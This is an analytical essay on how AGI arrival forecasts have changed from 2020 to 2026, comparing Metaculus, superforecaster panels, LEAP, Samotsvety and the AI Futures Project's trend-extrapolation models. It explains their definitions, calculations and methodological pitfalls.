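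In May DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. One forecaster, who had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system, responded by moving their forecast from 2034 to 2026.

Forecasters didn't see this second drop coming. Metaculus had asked them to guess what AGI date its top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. When Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) closed on 26 April, after the first fall, the median guess was May 2035. The answer turned out to be June 2030. (The question predates the strict AGI question, so it probably used an easier definition.)

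By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the strict question's date had moved from mid-2057 to 2040. That was about two-thirds of its shift between early spring 2022 and spring 2023, and ChatGPT can't explain it. ChatGPT may have contributed to the weak question's 2027 date, which someone noted nine days after the release, but so may Gato, which came out earlier that year.

By spring 2023, the forecast date for AGI under the strict definition had moved about another eight years earlier. The Decoder said recent advances, especially in language models, were probably the cause, and mentioned Microsoft researchers who saw a "glimpse of AGI" in GPT-4. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, suggested the new dates might be the "fire alarm" for AGI that some people had said would never come.

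**2025.** By early 2025 the strict date had moved another year and a half earlier, to April 2030, its earliest point, while the weak date had moved more than a year later. Over the rest of 2025 the strict date moved later, to June 2033.

The forecasters gave little explanation for the rise. Metaculus lets its members vote on "key factors", but in October 2025 the leading factor on the weak question was a Chinese war with Taiwan, with 27 votes. Another factor, an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, had 22 votes and was apparently a joke about Hitler.

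FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compared the crowd with individual forecasters who had published at least two dates. Most of these forecasters had also moved their dates later during 2025, a shift the article associates with a period when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were prominent.

Everyone in FutureSearch's comparison who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, which FutureSearch attributes to rapid progress at Anthropic. The strict Metaculus date moved only about nine months earlier between the end of October 2025 and mid-March 2026, then almost two years earlier between mid-March and late October 2026.

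It then fell another seven months in about six weeks. During those weeks, the AI Futures Project published its November update, which Metaculus forecasters added to the question's key factors as a reason to expect AGI sooner. The update may have led some of them to change their forecasts, or they may have reacted to the same evidence as the AI Futures Project.

The date forecast in December 2026 is only 11 days later than the one forecast in February 2025. But 21 months had passed, so the expected wait had shrunk from about five years to a little over three. The crowd had also become more certain. The middle half of its probability narrowed from about eleven and a half years in February 2025 to eight and a half in October 2026.

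### A crowd that keeps changing

The weak question had about 20 forecasters in early 2020, 747 by spring 2023 and around 1,800 by October 2026, so newcomers may account for some of the movement in its date. In April 2022, the person who recorded the 2045 date warned that recent news had brought in new forecasters. Newcomers also start with the highest weights, which increases their effect on the date.

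FutureSearch's comparison is the best available answer to this objection. The individuals in it changed their forecasts in the same directions as the crowd and at roughly the same times, so newcomers are unlikely to explain all of the movement in 2025 and 2026. But the group is small and hand-picked, and its earliest forecasts are from about 2023, so it is less useful for explaining the 2022 fall.

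Old forecasts have almost no influence on the strict question as long as other people keep forecasting, because Metaculus gives them less weight. A forecast can still stand for 18 years, since Metaculus by default withdraws it once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, and the question runs from 2020 to 2199.

### What the criteria can miss

80,000 Hours complained that the strict test is both too hard and too easy, and the weak question has drawn a similar complaint. A trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the betting site Manifold, bet against it because of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge and the rule that one system must do everything. Companies have little reason to train their best models on that game. So the weak date is partly a forecast of what companies will choose to build and test, which may be why it moved later after 2023 while the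 strict date moved earlier.

Some forecasters may think that a system already qualifies. On 26 October 2026, forecasters put a quarter of the weak question's probability on dates before 23 September. Part of this could come from people who hadn't updated their forecasts. But Metaculus asks for the date on which a system meets the criteria, even if its staff only confirm this later, so a forecaster can reasonably choose a date in the past.

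The crowd's answers to different questions have also been inconsistent. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* noticed that the crowd expected superintelligence about 10 months after weak AGI, but strict AGI 11 years after weak AGI. By October 2026 the conflict had nearly disappeared. The crowd then expected superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI, which puts it around January 2030, ten months before strict AGI. Far fewer people answer the superintelligence question (357 against about 1,900), so some inconsistency is to be expected.

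These flaws matter less for measuring changes of opinion than for predicting when AGI will arrive, because everyone forecasts on the same written criteria.

### Weak incentives

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site averages a forecaster's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. The strict question is scheduled to stay open for 179 years, so most of that time could count as zero. The best possible score on a question of this kind is about 183 points. Someone who held a perfect forecast from August 2020 until AGI arrived in April 2030 would earn about 10 points, because they would have held it for only 9.6 of the 179 years.

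Under this rule, forecasters still get the best expected score by entering what they believe. Without the zeros, they could gain by exaggerating the chance of early AGI. But the reward for careful work is tiny. Metaculus says in *Less Noise, More Truth* that its forecasters stake no money and mostly want to be right, learn and have fun, though they also compete for prizes and places on leaderboards. That is believable for a question this famous, though the jokes among the key factors suggest that not everyone takes it seriously.

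Metaculus has also analysed its forecasts on AI questions and found that they clearly beat naive baselines. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* contains the objection that nobody has shown crowds can forecast well this far ahead, especially for an unprecedented event. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* adds that the site's forecasts tend to be less accurate on questions where the crowd's forecast changes a lot, and the AGI forecast has probably changed more than most. The long-range objection was stronger in 2020, when the median forecast was 50 years away, than it is now, when the median is less than four years away.

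Manifold, where people bet with play money, provides a rough check on the Metaculus forecasts. In March 2025 its traders put the chance of weak AGI by the end of that year at 29%, close to what the Metaculus curve implied. In spring 2026 its copy of the strict Metaculus question had an expected date of 2036, a few years after the Metaculus median. But Manifold reports a mean, not a median, and only 23 people had traded.

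## Superforecasters and expert panels

Anyone can join Metaculus, but the Forecasting Research Institute chooses its forecasters. In 2022, its superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI. In spring 2026, they gave 2047 for AGI, so their forecast appears to have moved 13 years earlier. The experts' median date went from 2046 to 2050, so they appear to have become slightly more sceptical during four years of very fast progress.

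Neither comparison is reliable, because the institute changed the definition, the respondents and the form of the question. The best evidence of changed minds comes from 264 people who answered the same question twice, nine months apart. On average, they became a little more impressed with AI, but the question was about AI's impact on society, not when AGI would arrive.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the dates for "advanced AI":

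| Group | Forecasters | 5% chance | 50% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23 or 24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| Domain experts only | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

A single system counted as advanced AI if it passed a four-part test similar to the strict Metaculus one, with the video game Montezuma's Revenge replacing the task of building a model car. This probably made the test easier, because no robot had to build anything. The superforecasters' date was still 20 years later than the Metaculus crowd's at the time, so the 20-year gap probably understates their disagreement.

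The institute also asked for the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, would affirm by various years that AGI exists. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The experts' were 3%, 45.5% and 85%. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 medians puts the superforecasters' 50% date near 2077, 17 years later than their date for advanced AI, and the experts' near 2056, 10 years later than theirs.

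Forecasters gave far lower odds on a third version of the question. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that changes the world as much as that would. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert 25%. Yet the superforecasters who had answered the tournament's question thought AI was as likely as not to pass the four-part test by 2060.

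The main cause of that difference is probably that replacing all human labour sounds much harder than passing four tests. Some of it may also come from a change in who answered, since 78 superforecasters took the follow-up survey and only about 33 had given a date for advanced AI. The institute also offered no reward for accuracy in the follow-up. ChatGPT came out just as the survey began, but any effect it had should have raised the odds.

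In the teams' written arguments, forecasters who predicted early dates mostly extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two. Those who predicted late dates pointed to some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI, or argued that deep learning would need a fundamental breakthrough.

Some of the evidence for early dates was other people's forecasts. One team cited the move to an earlier date on Metaculus and the shorter timelines of Ajeya Cotra, who had modelled how much computing power transformative AI would need. It also repeated AI Impacts' misleading statement that the researchers' timeline had shortened by eight years since 2016. Forecasting groups that read each other can all change their forecasts in response to the same news or the same misleading comparison, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

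The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This gives little reason to prefer either group's date.

### Samotsvety in January 2023

Samotsvety is a small forecasting team whose track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. Its members met on 21 January 2023, seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to update their AGI forecasts. Samotsvety (2023) reports eight members' forecasts, which average a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

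The team counted AGI as having arrived when a system could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. A system could be economically powerful long before it passed this test, so the team told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

The team's 50% date of 2041 is the mean of eight individual medians (2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060), although it is often called a median. The median of those dates is 2038. The two most sceptical forecasters raised the mean to about three years above the median.

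Samotsvety had previously published a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, by late 2042. A straight line between its new figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% by 2042. That is a large increase, although Samotsvety described the old forecasts as "a bit lower" than the new ones. The team says almost the same people took part both times, so most of the increase probably came from forecasters changing their minds.

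Its members said they had spent more time on the subject and used the latest models a lot, and they cited Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI. They had also changed their method. Earlier they had relied more on rules such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of something unprecedented from how long people have tried without success. By January they were thinking more about how AI might progress year by year and what might interrupt it, such as a war over Taiwan.

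A rule like Laplace's hardly responds to news. Each additional year without AGI slightly lowers the estimated probability, however good that year's models are. Someone who forecasts year by year can react to each new model, so the team's change of method probably made its forecasts more sensitive to progress and moved its predicted date for AGI earlier.

The team warns that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part. It also thanks Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, as a contributor, so the views of superforecasters and people who model AI progress overlap a little.

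### What LEAP asks, and whom

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. It sends the same panel a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly every month. The panel began with about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

The experts are 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Only 20 of the industry group worked for one of five leading AI companies. This mix may matter less than one would expect. Across the first three waves, the institute compared each pair of expert groups on each question about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20.

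The institute asked about AGI dates in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much as a human.

A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describes the standard differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is stricter than the 90th percentile, so a panelist who used it would presumably give a later date.

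Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. They then assumed that this would happen and estimated when. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

The same panel expects AI to handle day-long programming tasks much sooner than AGI. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. So the experts expect about 20 years between that milestone and AGI. This gap is probably the biggest difference between them and forecasters who think automated programming would quickly speed up the rest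 of AI research.

### From a conditional date to an overall one

People often quote 2050 as the year by which LEAP's experts give AGI a 50% chance, but the experts gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. They also left a 20% chance that it doesn't. The overall chance of AGI by year *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 0.8 × *F*(*t*)

where *F*(*t*) is the chance by year *t* if AGI arrives before 2100.

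| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year when *P*(*t*) reaches 50%, which requires *F*(*t*) to be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, linear interpolation puts the median halfway between 2050 and 2065, near 2057. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is also about 40%. If their answers are spread out like the experts', their overall median is around 2054.

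This calculation is only an approximation, because it multiplies two medians that may belong to different people. Suppose three panelists give these answers:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The medians of the first and second columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the three panelists' own overall chances is 25%.

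The error disappears if the panelists who give AGI the highest chance also expect it soonest. If B and C swapped their middle figures, B's overall chance would be 40%, C's would be 15%, and the median would match the product of the medians exactly. Real panelists are probably closer to this second pattern, since most reasons to expect AGI at all are also reasons to expect it early. The 2057 date is therefore probably roughly right, but it could easily be off by a few years.

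The 2022 tournament's dates apparently carried no such condition, so the superforecasters' 2060 should be compared with the converted date of roughly 2054. The superforecasters then appear to have moved about six years earlier instead of 13, and the experts 11 years later instead of four.

The new definition is the most likely reason the experts' date became later. Beating strong professionals in every office occupation is much harder than passing four tests, and the 2022 follow-up survey had already shown how much a demanding definition can lower the odds. The change should have made the superforecasters' date later too. Their date became earlier anyway, so they probably came to expect faster progress, and under the old definition their date would probably have moved earlier by more than six years.

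Comparing the two groups within each survey avoids the problem of differing definitions, because both answered the same question. The superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts' in 2022, but three years earlier in 2026. Some of this reversal may come from choosing experts who were less inclined to expect AGI soon. The 2022 experts were about two dozen people who had joined a tournament on existential risk, while LEAP's experts are a broad panel with many economists and policy researchers.

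### The same people, nine months later

Wave 8 also asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040, repeating a question from the first wave in summer 2025. Panelists divided 100% probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, the highest, is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

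The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, and did the same for the public:

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. In 2025, the largest share of superforecasters (38%) thought AI would most likely be a technology of the decade. By 2026, the largest share (43%) thought it would be a technology of the century. The share of experts who chose technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%.

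About 74% of participants ended within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level. The average rose because slightly more people made large moves up than down. Some of the large moves in both directions are probably noise, since few people can remember how they divided 100% between ten vague levels nine months earlier.

Changes this small would mean little if the institute had asked two different groups, because the average could differ without anyone changing their mind. For example, if half of the first sample put AI at Level 9 and half at Level 7, the average would be 8.0. If the second sample happened to have 60% at Level 9 and 40% at Level 7, the average would be 8.2, a rise equal to the experts'.

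Asking the same people twice removes this problem and also reduces random error. Let σ² be the variance of people's answers and *n* the number of people in each wave. The change in the average then has a variance of

- 2σ² / *n* for two separate random samples
- 2σ²(1 − ρ) / *n* for the same people asked twice

where ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. If ρ were 0.7, a figure chosen only for illustration, 264 people asked twice would measure the change as precisely as two separate samples of 880.

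A matched comparison still has weaknesses. The 264 are roughly two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters the panel started with, and those who stayed may consider AI more important than those who dropped out do. Answering questions about AI every month could also change panelists' views in ways that don't happen to economists or computer scientists outside the panel. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why superforecasters moved twice as far as experts, since both groups went through the same process.

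The institute first asked the panel for AGI dates in Wave 8, so it hasn't published a similar comparison for them. Wave 9, in May and June, covered AI risks (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026), and Wave 10, which ended on 7 July, covered benefits (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The announcements of both waves mostly concern what would happen if AI progress were slow or rapid, and neither contains a new AGI date.

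LEAP's AGI dates are therefore seven months old, and the panel may now expect AGI sooner. Todd, a LEAP panelist, found that AI had already passed several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* also reports that most panelists had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

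### Asking people what a panel will conclude

The institute based LEAP's AGI question on what a majority of panelists would agree on, because it wants to score every forecast eventually and no official body decides when AGI has been reached. It had used a similar question in the first wave, when it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although panelists had been asked to predict each other's choices.

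A forum writer, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why a forecast about a panel differs from a forecast about the world. Imagine someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

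0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

so reporting the second number as the first would overstate this person's belief by 13 percentage points.

The actual question was even further from asking for a probability, because it asked for a share of people. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and also that those people would be wrong. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the panelists thought they were answering.

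The institute corrected the wording in its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, an economist who works on LEAP, defended this kind of question. He argued that a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully forecast the other experts' answers, and that the institute can reward that forecast for accuracy. Karger also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point.

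Karger's argument is a good reason to ask about the panel, but not to ask only about that. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggests first asking people for their own probability, then adding a question that the institute can score.

The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the worst of this problem, since panelists gave a probability and a date and didn't have to guess a share of votes. But they were still forecasting when a majority would agree that AGI had arrived. Experts might argue for years about whether a system beats strong professionals in every office occupation, so panelists who expect a long argument should give a later date than they would for AGI itself. The panel could also declare AGI too early, though that seems less likely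 with such a demanding definition.

### Economists and rapid progress

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public how likely they thought the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were by 2030. An ability counted only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

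The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which would satisfy many definitions of AGI. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do, but AI still works mainly as a collaborator. Economists therefore expect a lot of progress by 2030, but we can't tell from the combined figure how likely they think AGI is by then.

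Economists who forecast modest growth aren't necessarily sceptical about AI's abilities. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Even assuming rapid progress by 2030, the economists forecast annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050.

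That helps explain some of the very low odds from 2022. In its follow-up survey, the institute also asked about "transformative AI", defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070. A forecaster who shared the economists' view of growth could give the same answer and still expect AI to surpass people at most kinds of work decades before 2070.

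## Forecasters who model AI progress

LEAP's panelists estimate dates directly, while the AI Futures Project calculates them from measured trends. The project moved its dates later during 2025, mainly because its members found faults in their own model, and earlier in 2026, mainly because AI improved at coding faster than they had expected. Ege Erdil, who relies more on revenue and computing power, brought his forecast forward by about 18 years between 2023 and 2025, but still didn't expect AI to do all remote work until about 2045.

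### How a time horizon becomes a date

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a suite of 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

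ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

More capable agents have a higher α, and β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.5. At that length the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = α / β. For an 80% chance of success the left side is about 1.39, so the task must be shorter. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

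A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The best models' horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023 onward, or every 89 days counting only from 2024.

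To get a date, forecasters also have to decide what horizon would amount to an Automated Coder (AC), which could replace a leading company's human programmers. If the horizon is *h* at time *T*₀, doubles every *d* months and has to reach *H*, the AC arrives at

*T* = *T*₀ + *d* × log₂(*H* / *h*)

Suppose that the best model at the start of 2026 has an 80% horizon of one hour, that an AC needs an 80% horizon of three working years, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. The horizon must grow from one hour to 6,000, which takes about 12.5 doublings. At 5.5 months each, those take 69 months. Changing the two assumptions gives these dates:

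| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | October 2031 | March 2030 |
| One year | January 2031 | August 2029 |

The shorter doubling time brings the AC forward by 17 to 19 months, while cutting the requirement by two-thirds brings it forward by only seven to nine, because a horizon three times longer takes about one and a half extra doublings. But forecasters' uncertainty about the requirement spans far more than a factor of three. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether an AC would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. That range covers about ten doublings, which at four months each would spread the date over almost three and a half years.

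### A trend that may bend

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from this extrapolation and adjusts it for three possibilities. The trend could slow if companies cannot keep adding chips, money and staff at the present rate. AI may increasingly speed up its own development, and with it the trend. Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier than the last. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

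Even a small bend in the trend changes the forecast a lot. If each doubling in the example took 10% less time than the one before, the 12.5 doublings would take about 40 months instead of 69, and the AC would arrive in May 2029. Any number of doublings would fit within 55 months. The effect is similar in the real model, where a plain exponential trend put the AC in 2034, five years later than the bending one, with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged.

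The group runs many simulations with different settings, and each forecaster then adjusts the result using their own judgement. In December 2025, Lifland moved the AC median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data.

### Why the dates moved later in 2025

When the group forecasts AGI, it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project has published a history of its two main forecasters' medians:

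| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts shrank from 11 years to three while they were writing *AI 2027*. Lifland cites early results from the group's own model, better scores than expected on a test of AI research tasks, and time spent around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo attributes his change mainly to an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing about how much would remain to be done once AI did well on benchmarks. Lifland and Kokotajlo had influenced each other, so their forecasts in April 2025 weren't independent.

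Both then moved later. Lifland's change in July followed corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. The group replaced the model altogether in December. With Lifland's settings, the old one had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the AC, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly like this:

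| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates of the time-horizon trend and other settings | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments, as well as people | 1 year |

The two-year item came partly from a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, although each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. A bug also inflated the benefit from half-capable AI.

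About 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability growing more slowly than the model's old settings implied. The group says that improving the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

Kokotajlo wasn't comfortable with the result. He felt that the AC couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model and planned to revisit the question within a few months.

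### Why the dates moved earlier in 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved the AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their TED-AI medians moved about a year and a half earlier too. Kokotajlo and colleagues list four main causes:

- They switched to METR's new task suite, Time Horizon 1.1.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland).
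- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that an AC would need from three years to one, having been impressed by Opus 4.6.

These causes overlap, and part of the faster trend comes from METR's new task suite rather than from faster progress. When METR retested models on it, GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% to 57%, depending on the version, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. For the same models, the doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new suite is better, so the group was right to use it.

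The new models are the stronger evidence, because their horizons could have fallen below the fast trend and didn't. The lower requirement for an AC is mostly a judgement about one impressive model. It probably contributed little to the overall change, since Lifland moved his forecast about as far as Kokotajlo did without lowering the requirement.

After this revision, the AGI medians of the AI Futures Project's two best-known forecasters had moved in opposite directions since January 2024. Kokotajlo's was about two years later, and Lifland's was about five years earlier.

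By August, Kokotajlo's AC median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Brendan Halstead's first forecast had a median of January 2029. All three gave a 10% chance of an AC by the first half of 2027, but they gave a 90% chance only by April 2030 (Kokotajlo), January 2050 (Halstead) and October 2070 (Lifland).

Lifland and colleagues also stated for the first time that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically possible, without, for example, a government slowdown. This assumption can only make the dates earlier, but it probably explains little of the change since April because some of them had already been making it. They revised the dates again in November, after METR's review of Anthropic's internal data.

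### Coding uplift and revenue

In August the group gave most weight to coding uplift (how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI), and less to time horizons and revenue. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If the uplift is *u* now, *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months and an AC corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is

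*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the simple formula gives May 2028 as the date for the AC. The full model also includes effects such as AI speeding up AI research.

An uplift target is easier to choose than a time horizon, and errors in it change the forecast less. Using the full model's suggested uplift of 32 for an AC, instead of 20, delays the date by only three or four months. The present uplift is the weak point, because nobody has measured it well. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a present uplift of 1.2 would put the AC in spring 2029,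 and 4 would put it in autumn 2027.

The doubling time also rests on weak evidence. Employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that *u* − 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo used five months in deference to other researchers. If employees always exaggerate by the same factor, the growth rate implied by their estimates could still be about right, but they may have exaggerated more as the models improved.

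For the revenue method, the group relates AI companies' revenue to a general index of AI capability, extrapolates it, and guesses how much the leading company would be earning when it reached an AC. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same person chose the settings for all three, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favored its existing views.

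### The case for later dates

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which estimates the computing power AGI would need by comparison with the human brain, originally gave a date of 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model for faster growth in computing power and better algorithms moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034.

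Erdil, who used to work at Epoch AI, expects a much longer wait. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo's median wait until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was four years, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, or about 2045. Automating all remote work is, if anything, harder than automating 99% of it, so the change in wording can't explain why Erdil's forecast moved about 18 years earlier. The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo roughly halved, from 36 years to 17, almost entirely because Erdil's forecast changed.

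In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu also expected AGI in 2045 or later. He and Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Without an earlier date from Besiroglu, we can't tell whether his forecast changed.

Erdil bases his dates on Nvidia's revenue, because nearly everyone who builds AI buys Nvidia's chips. People worldwide earn perhaps $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely, and Erdil assumes AI would be doing all of that work once Nvidia's revenue reached the same amount. If the revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown by about the same dollar amount each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

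That assumption accounts for most of the difference. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. If every doubling takes a year, all seven take seven years. If each takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, they take 26 years. Erdil cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it doubled at most twice more in the next 25 years.

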